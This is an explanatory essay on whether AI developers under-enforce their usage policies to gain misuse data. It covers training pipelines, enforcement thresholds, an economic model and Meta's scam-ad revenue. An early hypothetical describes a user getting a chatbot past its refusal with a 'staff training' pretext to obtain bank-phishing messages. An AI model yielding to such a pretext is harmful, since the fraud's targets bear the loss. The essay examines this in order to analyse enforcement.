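# Do AI developers tolerate risky use because it produces training data?

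## How risky use becomes training data, and what would show that a firm tolerates it

Some users break the rules that companies set for their AI systems, for example by asking a chatbot to draft a fraudulent email or by reading a phone while a car steers itself. The company usually ends up with a record of what happened, and it uses such records to improve its systems. A company that stops dangerous behaviour may therefore lose data it could have used. It is hard to establish whether AI developers respond to that incentive, because a firm can have many other reasons to tolerate risky use.

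Risky use here means using a system in a way that breaks its rules or endangers the user or others, whether or not anyone intends harm. A safeguard is anything a developer does to prevent or stop such use, including model refusals, filters, driver-monitoring cameras, age checks and account bans.

### From a prompt to a training set

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot to write text messages that pretend to come from a bank and ask for a password. The model refuses. The user says the messages are for a staff training course, and the model writes five of them. The user clicks the thumbs-up button and asks for a Spanish version. By now a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs or outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless, has given the conversation a high score for fraud. A reviewer at the company may open the conversation and ban the account, or it may go unreviewed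 and the user may return the next day.

Either way, the company holds the prompts, the outputs, the rating, the score and any verdict by the reviewer. The records that risky use leaves behind are misuse data, and they can outlast the account. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations with its Claude chatbots for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?* Its training notice lists chats "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among the sources of its training data.

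The most direct route from the conversation to a new model is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on chosen examples. An engineer could take the request with the staff-training story, replace the five messages with a refusal, and train the model on the corrected pair so that it is less likely to comply when given that story. The uncorrected transcript could also go into a general pool of chats, where it would look like any other chat unless a classifier had flagged it as fraud. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

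Developers often use ratings to train a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot until that model scores its answers highly. The fraudster's thumbs-up counts as approval of the five messages, so training on it pushes the chatbot towards writing more of them unless someone filters it out. King and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google explicitly list user feedback as training data, while the other four firms' policies leave this unclear.

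The reviewer's verdict turns the conversation into a labelled example for training the next classifier. Such examples are scarce for some kinds of misuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points to a lack of data for building filters against less commonly prohibited uses, such as self-harm.

Finally, the developer can add the prompts to a fixed set of tests that it runs on every new model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) shows why real cases are useful for this. Before opening its GPT-3 language model to outside developers, the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware. It then also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it built its own tests and classifiers. It also used those classifiers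 to filter the training text for later models, which means that its work on safeguards improved the main product too.

The company would get much of this value without tolerating risky use. The first request and the staff-training story reached it whether or not the model complied. A tolerated session is one instance of risky use that the firm could have stopped but did not. Its yield includes only the records that a prompt stop would have prevented, which here are the outputs, the rating, the Spanish version and the next day's session. That yield may be close to nothing for a team that needs examples of fraudulent requests, but it could be most of the value for a product that learns from long conversations.

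### What enforcement consists of

An acceptable use policy is a legally binding document in which a developer prohibits certain uses of its models. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them and OpenAI had 46, while some small firms had about a dozen or fewer. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in the version in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit fraud, weapons development and attempts to get around the company's safeguards, among many other things. They also let the company grant exceptions to particular partners.

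OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists several ways to find violations, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users can also report each other. For violent content, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read the flagged activity in context, then dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. OpenAI can warn users, limit their access or ban them. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

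Even a firm with no interest in the data would let some risky use through. At each step it needs an enforcement threshold, which is how sure it must be that someone is breaking a rule before it acts. Suppose users hold a million conversations in a day and 1,000 involve fraud. With a low threshold, a classifier might catch 900 of the frauds but also flag 1% of the innocent conversations, or 9,990, so about eleven flags in twelve would be wrong. With a higher threshold, it might flag only 0.05% of the innocent conversations, or about 500, but miss 400 of the frauds. The firm can pay people to review the flags, but they never see the frauds that the classifier missed.

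A better classifier makes the choice easier. In November 2026, OpenAI released one for images of child sexual abuse, trained with help from the US clearing house for reports of such material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. At one firm that tried it early, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. Developers seldom publish such figures. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) complain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have had to rely on very few classifiers, all opaque, to find previously unidentified abuse images. Without error rates, an outsider cannot tell whether a firm has chosen a high threshold or has a poor classifier.

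Some of the innocent conversations that a firm wrongly flags are important. Klyman gives the examples of charities that try to make drug use safer, whose questions resemble those of dealers, and safety researchers, who risk losing their accounts for probing a model's weaknesses. An account ban harms such users far more than a single refusal does, which is a reason to require more certainty before banning a user than before refusing a request.

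Reporting a user to the police requires even more certainty. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after staff reviewed it. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. After the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria (O'Leary 2026). OpenAI had also missed the attacker's second account, which it discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

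### The question, and six other answers to it

A firm under-enforces when it stops less risky use than would be best, counting the harm to everyone. It may do so for reasons unrelated to data. The data motive contributes only if the value of the data makes the firm enforce less than it otherwise would. The relevant comparison is with the same firm under the same law, with the same customers and classifiers, but with records from which it could learn nothing. If that firm would choose the same threshold, the data motive does not affect enforcement, however useful the records are and however lax the threshold. The value of the data could also lead a firm to enforce more, since a firm that trains on its users' chats has some reason to keep fraudsters out of them.

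Money is the obvious other reason to tolerate risky use, and growth is a related one. Neither requires a firm to keep transcripts. A fraudster may pay for a subscription, and a scam advertiser pays for every advertisement. Each ban also lowers the count of active users that a firm shows to investors, and the firm may want that count to rise long before those users bring in a profit. Klyman suggests that developers who want commercial uptake may do without an acceptable use policy altogether, since cautious lawyers at client firms could steer those firms to a model with fewer restrictions.

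Moderation also costs money because reviewers must be paid and trained. Klyman noted in 2024 that companies were releasing models quickly while cutting the teams that enforce the rules. A firm that skimps on moderation leaves records unread, which seems inconsistent with valuing them as training data, although automated training can use chats that no person has read.

A firm may also tolerate some risky use because of what it thinks it owes its users. It may fear blocking legitimate users, since a threshold strict enough to catch more risky use also blocks more legitimate use. Or it may believe that adults should be free to say and ask most things, a view it could hold even if its classifier made no mistakes. OpenAI says it holds both concerns, promising to keep its rules from becoming "overly restrictive" and committing itself to "intellectual freedom". A firm can easily make such statements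 without meaning them, but they may still be true.

The last possibility is that the firm did not know. Klyman cites a long list of methods by which users get round safeguards, and the second Tumbler Ridge account escaped a system that OpenAI had built to catch banned users who return. A firm cannot be said to tolerate a session that it could not have detected. When developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, users can run the models on their own machines, where the developer can neither watch nor intervene and receives no records. Enforcement is therefore weakest where the data motive is absent, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a data motive from weak enforcement elsewhere.

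### Three tests

The first test is whether the firm uses data from risky use and whether that data helps. A privacy policy stating that the firm "may use" the data does not show that it does. An inventory of training sets, a technical report that names the source, or sworn testimony from an engineer would settle that question. The best evidence of whether the data helps is an experiment in which the developer trains two copies of a model, one with the records and one without, and compares them on the same tasks. The copy without the records should get the best available substitute, such as prompts from red teaming, in which the developer authorises people to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The experiment then measures the benefit of data that the firm could get only by tolerating risky use, rather than the benefit of having any data at all.

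The second is discretion, meaning whether the firm could have enforced more and what it would knowingly have lost by doing so. An internal memo estimating the losses from a stricter threshold would show this, as would a trial in which some users get a stricter filter and the firm counts both the abuse prevented and the legitimate users lost. A rule that the firm later tightens without any new technology is weaker evidence, because it shows that the firm had a choice but not what it would have lost. OpenAI's revised criteria for police referrals are an example. Counts of enforcement actions alone show very little. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for that number, which could reflect strict treatment of a few threats or lax treatment of many.

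The third test, link, requires evidence that the data, and not another motive, drove the choice, and is the hardest to pass. The clearest evidence would be a record of the decision in which staff argue against a stricter safeguard because it would leave them with less data. Without such a record, one can look for cases where the value of the data changes and little else does. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training, so a firm that allows a given request on consumer accounts but blocks it on business accounts would need to explain the difference. Business customers differ in other ways, though, such as paying more and having lawyers. A comparison over time is possible at Anthropic, which used to train only on the chats of consumers who had agreed to it and in 2025 began training on consumer chats by default. A fall in its rate of bans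 just after the switch would be suggestive, but no more than that, because an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already let the company train its safety systems on flagged chats.

The timing of a decision can sometimes rule out data collection as the motive. OpenAI was banning the Tumbler Ridge account anyway when it decided not to call the police, so not calling them gained it no further data from that account. The reason O'Leary gives is that what staff could see at the time did not meet the company's threshold for a referral. According to the letter, referrals in general are hard decisions, in which the company tries to protect users' privacy and still act when public safety requires it.

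The source of the evidence matters in all three tests. A complaint filed in court is an allegation, but an internal email quoted in it is documentary evidence, though selected by the plaintiff's lawyers. When a company makes an unflattering admission about what it does with data, that is good evidence of the practice, but its own account of why it left a safeguard weak is poor evidence of the reason. King and colleagues argue that the need for training data gives developers an incentive to collect as much as possible from their own customers. That inference is reasonable and makes the data motive plausible, but it is not evidence that any developer left a safeguard weaker in order to collect more.

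## An economic model of the enforcement decision

A firm that blocks a risky session pays for the blocking and loses the session's data, while a firm that tolerates it keeps the data but may have to pay for the harm. How much the data affects that choice depends on what one more record is worth to the firm and on the size of the other costs and benefits. Economists have studied the value of such data mostly in markets like web search, where a firm can learn from its customers without harming anyone. Harm can be added with a small model that reuses most of its parts from that earlier work.

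### Why firms give something up to get data

Learning by doing is improvement that comes from producing or operating something, which lowers later costs or raises later quality. Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economic theory with *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He drew on an engineer's finding that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type is proportional to N^(−1/3), so the eighth takes half the hours of the first and the thousandth takes a tenth. He also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose by almost 2% a year for fifteen years without new investment. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, he concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. If the same holds for data, a developer learns more from the user who invents the staff-training story than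 from the thousandth user who copies it.

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2024) treats data as a by-product of ordinary sales. Each firm has to guess the best way to make its product, and the best way keeps changing. Every unit it produces yields noisy data about what currently works best. A firm that produces more therefore guesses better and makes a better product, which gives it reason to produce even more. The result is a data feedback loop, in which use of the product generates data that improves it and attracts more use.

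Because of this loop, each sale brings in data as well as money, so a firm should charge a little less than it otherwise would, and a new firm may sell at a loss for a while. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to the early years of Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made large profits. If data is valuable enough, a firm will give its product away, which they describe as barter because customers exchange their data for the product. They estimate that counting this data would have made official US output figures 3% to 6% higher in each year between 2003 and 2018.

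Competition can push firms further in the same direction. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that improve their products by learning from customers. A product becomes more valuable as the firm serves more people, until further data adds nothing. Some of the learning is across users, as when Google Maps predicts traffic from all its drivers' movements, and some is within one user, as when a smart thermostat learns a household's habits. To win this month's customers, a firm will offer a subsidy of up to the difference between the future profits it expects if it wins and those it expects if it loses. That difference includes the benefit of keeping the data from its rival.

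In the basic version of the model, the firm that creates more value in the long run wins, so these subsidies are not wasteful. Customers think only about today's product and price, but the subsidy makes them choose as if they cared about future improvements too. This result depends on firms being free to set their prices. If both products had to be free, customers would compare only the current versions and might choose the firm that creates less value. The result also depends on the subsidy being a transfer, in which customers gain what the firm gives up. When a firm instead gets its data by tolerating fraud, most of the harm falls on the people who receive the text messages, and competition between the two firms gives neither a reason to take that harm into account.

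### What the data does to other people

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. The harm from risky use is often an externality, and the records of that use can create others, including benefits.

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the fact that any number of firms can use the same data at once. For example, each mile a self-driving car travels produces data that could improve the cars of Tesla, Uber and Waymo alike. Wide sharing would therefore bring large gains, but a firm may hoard its data for fear that a rival will use it to take over its market. Jones and Tonetti (2020) give a numerical example in conference slides with the same title. In it, firms would ideally share 66% of their data with each other. When firms own the data, they share only 16% and use all of their own, which is too much once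 customers' privacy is taken into account. The loss is equivalent to an 11% cut in everyone's consumption. A law against sharing would cause a loss equivalent to a 66% cut.

The same reasoning applies to misuse data. A developer that discovers a new way around its model's refusals could make the users of every chatbot slightly safer by telling its competitors. If it keeps the transcript to itself, most of that benefit is lost.

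A data externality is the effect that one person's data has on others, for instance by revealing facts about them or changing a model they use. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explain how this effect lowers the price of data. In their simplest example, a platform values information about each of two people at 1. The first person values her privacy at one half, so she sells. The two people are so alike that her sale reveals almost everything about the second person, who then has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. The second sale in turn lowers the price the first person can get, so the platform gets both sets of data for close to zero. If the second person values her privacy at 3, the platform gains about 2, while the two people together lose about 3.5. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

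Data externalities can also be positive. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) describes a company that collects data from shoppers, shares it with other shoppers and sells it to a producer. Shoppers benefit from learning about their own tastes from other people's data, but are hurt when the producer uses the data to set prices. The company has to compensate each shopper only for how her own disclosure affects her, not for what other people's data reveals about her or what hers reveals about them. As the number of shoppers grows, each shopper's data adds less new information, so its price falls further below its value to society.

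Chatbot users are in a similar position. The people a fraudster writes to or about are in a worse one, because nobody asked them for anything. A developer can therefore expect to pay almost nothing for misuse data beyond what it spends or loses by tolerating the sessions that produce it.

Firms may also value data because it helps them take customers from rivals, a private gain called business stealing that adds nothing for society as a whole. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms make efficient choices in the long run when data only improves products. When one firm's use of data also makes its rivals' products less valuable, for example by reaching their customers first, firms produce too much and trade too much data. In the extreme case, the losses from business stealing cancel out all the gains from data.

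### The firm's choice and the best choice for everyone

Suppose that m risky sessions reach a firm each month and that it blocks a share e of them. Blocking the obvious ones costs little. To catch more, the firm has to lower its enforcement threshold, which leads to many more mistakes, as with the fraud classifier described earlier. The model therefore sets the total cost of blocking at ½ke², which quadruples when e doubles. This cost includes the losses from wrongly blocking innocent users, and k is higher for a firm with a poor classifier.

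The other quantities describe one tolerated session. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real firm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Risky sessions per month | 1,000 |
| k | How steeply the cost of blocking rises | 10,000 |
| h | Harm to society from a tolerated session | $10 |
| p | What the firm expects to pay for that harm | $3 |
| r | The firm's revenue from the session | $1 |
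| v | Value of the session's data to the firm | $1.50 |
| φ | Share of v that is business stealing | 0 to 1 |
| s | Benefit of the data to others | $0.50 |

The payment p covers fines, compensation and lost reputation, each weighted by its probability, so a 30% chance of paying $10 counts as $3. The value v covers only information that the firm would lose by stopping the session promptly and could not get just as well from red teaming.

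The firm tolerates (1 − e)m sessions. Each of them costs it p, less the revenue and the data it gains, so its total cost for the month is

½ke² + (1 − e)m(p − r − v).

A small increase in e raises the first term at the rate ke and lowers the second at the rate m(p − r − v). The firm does best where the two are equal:

ke = m(p − r − v).

The best choice for society weighs the same cost of blocking against different benefits. The whole harm h counts, whoever bears it, and p drops out because it only determines how much of that harm the firm ends up paying for. The revenue r drops out too, on the view that a fraudster's subscription fee comes from the victims and is no gain to society. The data counts, except for the part that is business stealing, and so does the benefit to others. The optimum is therefore

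ke = m(h − (1 − φ)v − s).

Subtracting the firm's equation from society's gives the amount by which the firm undervalues blocking one more session:

h − p + r − s + φv.

When this gap is positive, the firm under-enforces. The harm it does not pay for, h − p, widens the gap, as does its revenue from risky use. The benefit to others narrows the gap, because the firm ignores that benefit and so has too little reason to collect the data. The value of the data appears only in the last term, multiplied by φ. If none of that value is business stealing, the term is zero, and even very valuable data does not widen the gap. Better products and safeguards are real benefits, so society, like the firm, should accept somewhat more risky use to get them.

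### The example in numbers

With these figures, the cost of blocking one more session is $10 multiplied by the share already blocked, so it rises from near zero for the first session to near $10 for the last. The firm loses $3 − $1 − $1.50 = $0.50 on each session it tolerates, so it blocks sessions until blocking another would cost more than $0.50, which happens when 5% are blocked. If the data were worthless to the firm, it would lose $2 on each tolerated session and would block 20%.

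| Value of the data | Firm blocks | Optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (v = 0) | 20% | 95% | 75 points |
| $1.50, no business stealing (φ = 0) | 5% | 80% | 75 points |
| $1.50, all business stealing (φ = 1) | 5% | 95% | 90 points |

Most of the gap comes from unpaid harm, which accounts for $7 per session. Business stealing adds at most $1.50.

The data motive does harm even when φ is zero, despite the equal gaps in the first two rows. Because of the data, the firm tolerates 950 sessions a month instead of 800, and the extra 150 cause $1,500 of harm. The data from each session is worth $1.50 to the firm and $0.50 to others, so society has a net loss of $8 on each extra session. The firm could have blocked each of them for $2 or less. If it ignored the value of its data and blocked 20%, society would be better off by about $1,000 a month. The data would justify tolerating these sessions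 only if the firm were already blocking about 80%, and it blocks only 5%.

Even a small increase in v can end enforcement. In the example, raising v from $1.50 to $2 brings r + v up to p, so the firm no longer loses anything by tolerating a session and blocks none. A firm that expects to pay $9 per session instead of $3 would block 80% of sessions if its data were worthless and 65% if the data were worth $1.50. The same change in data value would reduce the first firm's blocking from 20% to 5%. Both firms block 15 percentage points less, but that is three-quarters of the first firm's enforcement and less than a fifth of the second's. The data motive therefore has the largest proportional effect on firms that already have little reason to enforce.

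The data can also have negative value, as with the fraudster's thumbs-up. A firm that expects such records to cost it $1 per session, for instance because it has to find and remove them, would block 30%.

An outsider cannot infer a data motive from the enforcement rate alone. A firm with worthless data would also block 5% if it earned $2.50 from each risky session, or if it earned the original $1 but its classifier was bad enough to raise k to 40,000. To tell such firms from one that wants the data, the outsider needs to see how e responds when only v changes, which is the link test in symbols.

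Several simplifications could make the optimum too high. The model assumes that the firm bears the full cost of wrongly blocking someone, but people who lose an account they rely on may suffer far more than the firm does. If the true cost to society were twice as high, the optimum with no business stealing would be 40%, not 80%. Leaving out r also ignores a real benefit when the person who pays is the one at risk and enjoys the product, such as a driver who likes to look away from the road. Counting that dollar as a benefit would lower the optimum by another 10 points in the original example.

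Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The number of risky sessions is fixed in the model, but fraudsters may move to whichever chatbot tolerates them. Risky sessions are also equally harmful in the model, but a real firm can block the most dangerous ones first, so even a low rate of blocking might prevent a lot of harm.

### How the value of the data changes over time

So far v has been a fixed number, but a firm usually learns less from the ten-thousandth example of something than from the tenth. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect with internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. As Bing serves more results for queries that are new to it, the share of searches that lead to a click rises logarithmically, so each doubling of the data brings the same improvement. Allcott and colleagues estimate that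 access to Google's much larger store of data would raise Bing's click rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%, but they call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions.

An average of this kind can hide large differences between common and rare cases. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Cliqz, a small German search engine, kept its algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of user data it used. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries and did almost nothing for popular ones. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so more data could still improve the engine considerably.

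Risky use probably follows the same pattern. A developer that already has a million examples of attempted bank fraud gains little from one more, but a new trick, or a kind of misuse it has few examples of, could still be valuable. This fits Klyman's observation that developers lack data for some self-harm filters. A single v for all risky use is therefore too simple, and a firm that wanted data would have the most reason to tolerate unusual sessions.

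How quickly v falls also depends on substitutes for human data. Cai (2026) argues in *The AI Skill Trap* that artificial data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises against a score, can replace human data where success is clearly defined and feedback is frequent, as in formal mathematics and games. They work less well where feedback comes late and is a matter of opinion, as in legal analysis or clinical judgement. Cai is writing about how workers acquire skills, but the distinction also helps to separate kinds of risky use. A developer can generate thousands of attempts to obtain a phishing message and check automatically which ones succeed. It is much harder to simulate what a lonely user writes after three months of daily conversation, or to tell whether the replies helped that user.

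If returns to data diminish, the firm in the example blocks more risky sessions as its data accumulates. Suppose the total benefit of data is logarithmic, so that the value of one more session, v, is inversely proportional to the number the firm already has. If v is $1.50 when the firm has data from 10,000 risky sessions, it is $2 at 7,500, $0.75 at 20,000 and about $0.38 at 40,000. A firm that starts with 1,000 sessions blocks nothing for the first six and a half months. About fourteen months later it has 20,000 sessions and blocks 12.5% of new ones, and that share approaches 20% over time. The data motive weakens without any change in the law or the firm's principles, but the firm has tolerated about 19,000 risky sessions by the time it reaches 20,000.

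It may never fade completely, because data goes out of date. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, old data loses value as the world changes, and a firm that knows a lot loses a larger fraction of its knowledge than a firm that knows little. Fraudsters also change their methods, partly in response to safeguards. If 5% of the firm's data becomes useless each month, its store stops growing at around 17,700 sessions. At that point v is about $0.85, and the firm keeps blocking between 11% and 12% as long as nothing else changes.

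v may also differ between firms that collect identical data because their customer numbers grow at different rates. A record is worth the present value of the profits it will add. Suppose the data from one session adds 9 cents a month to profits at first, this benefit shrinks by 5% a month as the data ages, and the firm discounts future profits by 1% a month. The data is then worth 9 cents divided by 6%, the sum of the two rates, or $1.50. If the number of customers grows by 2% a month, each improvement reaches more people over time, so the divisor falls to 4% and v rises to $2.25. The growing firm therefore blocks nothing, although its data is the same and improves the product by the same amount in the first month.

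Young firms in a race are the most likely to be in this position. Hagiu and Wright (2021) explain in *Data-enabled learning* that an entrant with less data and more to learn will sacrifice more of its current profit to win customers than the incumbent. An incumbent that has already learned all it can from its customers has no reason to sacrifice profit for more data. In some fields, such as speech recognition, no firm has much reason to do so, because better algorithms and public data sets have removed most of the value of customers' data. For firms still in the race, v also includes the advantage of keeping customers' data away from a rival. Where that advantage only moves customers from one firm to another, φ is also higher, which widens the gap between the firm's choice and the best one.

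The youngest firms may be an exception. Hagiu and Wright also consider an S-shaped learning curve, in which the first data brings little improvement because a firm needs a minimum amount before it can learn much. A firm that looks only at the next month would then see little value in its first few thousand sessions and might enforce more strictly than it will a year later. A firm that plans further ahead, or has investors who do, will want those sessions anyway, because it needs them to reach the steep part of the curve.

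## Meta's scam advertisements and the evidence from social media

Firms rarely publish what they earn from risky use or what they expect to pay for it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, estimated both for fraudulent advertising. Reuters obtained the estimates in a cache of internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote over about four years. The resulting stories, from November and December 2025, won a Pulitzer Prize and appear together in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

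In this case, advertisers break the rules, and the victims are mostly users who see their ads. Meta faces much the same decision as a chatbot developer, except that its classifier scores advertisers instead of conversations.

### The size of the business

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. The category included illegal gambling and banned medical products. A narrower estimate covered only "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion of these ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, according to Reuters.

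Those two figures imply that Meta earned roughly $1.30 for every thousand views of a higher-risk ad. The average harm must have been larger, because fraudsters who stay in business take more from their victims than they spend on advertising. According to a May 2025 estimate by Meta's safety staff, one in every three scams that succeeded in the United States involved a Meta platform.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the 10% projection was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but declined to give it. His objection applies less to the $7 billion figure, which counts only ads with clear signs of fraud.

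### How money set the thresholds

Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. To see what such a rule implies, let q be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, A the firm's loss from banning an honest advertiser, and B its loss from keeping a fraudulent one. Banning is the cheaper choice when

qB > (1 − q)A,

so the firm should ban whenever q exceeds A/(A + B). That threshold is 95% when A is 19 times B. A firm that chose 95% in this way would regard the loss of one honest advertiser as being as bad as keeping 19 fraudulent ones.

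B can be this small because it leaves out most of the harm. Victims bear their own losses, while the fraudster pays Meta for the ads. If Meta had to repay enough victims to make B ten times larger, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 66%. Meta may have arrived at 95% some other way, and a high threshold for bans can be reasonable because a mistaken ban might ruin a small business. With a high threshold, the harm to users depends largely on how Meta treats advertisers it suspects but does not ban.

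Advertisers on Meta's platforms compete in auctions, and from 2024 Meta made suspected fraudsters below the 95% level pay more to win. Suppose the winner of an auction normally pays just enough to beat the runner-up, but a suspect must beat the runner-up by 50%. A fraudster willing to pay $10 would once have beaten an honest bid of $6 and paid $6. He now pays $9. Against an honest bid of $8 he would need $12, so he loses. The platform shows fewer scam ads and earns more from those that remain.

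There is a good argument for such a penalty. An advertiser who is 60% likely to be a fraudster may not deserve a ban, and a higher price reduces the number of people who see the ads. Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If so, Meta gave up some money to reduce fraud. But the penalty goes to Meta and not to the victims, which makes B smaller and so weakens the case for banning the advertisers who keep paying. For example, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but did not say when.

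Meta also required more proof before acting against advertisers who spent more. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. In the formula, a big customer has a larger A, so the threshold for banning it is higher.

A third device was a limit on how much revenue Meta could lose through enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered losses from blocking scam ads and from blocking "benign" ones by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager wrote. Under a limit like this, a team that has used up its allowance may be unable to act against an advertiser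 even when the evidence is overwhelming. The limit also gives the team a reason to leave big fraudsters alone, since blocking one who spends $10 million uses up twice as much of the allowance as blocking a hundred who spend $50,000 each.

Higher-risk scam ads earned Meta about $3.5 billion every six months, so $135 million would cover the removal of only 4% of them if nobody else bought the space. Another advertiser usually would, which would lower the net cost of removing a scam ad. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support his account. After a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Meta probably could not do that if 0.15% were a strict limit on all its enforcement,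 although the limit may have applied to only one team.

Finally, Meta compared its scam revenue with the fines it expected. In one document, it anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, staff wrote that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", and that this was almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. In the notation of the economic model, the expected payment p was below the revenue r, so fines alone gave Meta no reason to block these ads. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, but Stone denied that this was company policy.

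Taiwan shows how Meta responded when p rose. Regulators there threatened to fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an advertiser whose identity it had not verified. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads then fell by 96%. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found a fall of at most 29%, but they measured only the immediate effect of verification on all scam ads, and the ministry's figure may also reflect the ad-scanning system that Taiwan had introduced. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's algorithms showed the blocked ads and recovered much of the lost revenue.

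### The China team

Meta cannot offer its social networks in China, but Chinese companies can buy ads aimed at foreigners. They spent more than $18 billion in 2024, over a tenth of Meta's revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

One cause was the way Meta sold the ads. Eleven large Chinese agencies recruited most of the advertisers, and Meta gave these agencies special protection. When its automated systems flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a human reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives".

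In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China, and in the second half of the year the share of its Chinese revenue from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Ten percentage points of Chinese revenue were worth about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 sales. Then, according to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". The company disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 banned ads were back to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

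This comes close to an experiment on how much Meta's choices affected abuse. The firm and the market were the same throughout, but the rate of abuse fell by half when Meta tried harder and rose when it stopped. Some of the rebound might have happened anyway, as fraudsters found ways around the team. But Meta chose to readmit new agencies in order to "unlock" revenue. Half of the advertising from newly verified agencies, worth $240 million a year, broke Meta's rules, and Stone said the company reimposed the freeze in late 2024 for that reason.

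Meta disputes the account of how the team ended. Stone told Reuters that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did. The later documents are harder to reconcile with redoubled efforts, because they show that in February 2025 managers dropped the aim of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and decided instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said after publication that the decision freed resources for the most serious harms worldwide.

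In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the biggest spenders. A colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, but wanted to check that the advertising growth staff would not object. Stone said that those figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

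### Meta's record and the courts

Stone defended Meta in November 2025 by saying that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads that year. A count of removals shows little by itself. The fall in reports is better evidence, but reports can also fall because users give up on reporting. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, which would discourage users from reporting again.

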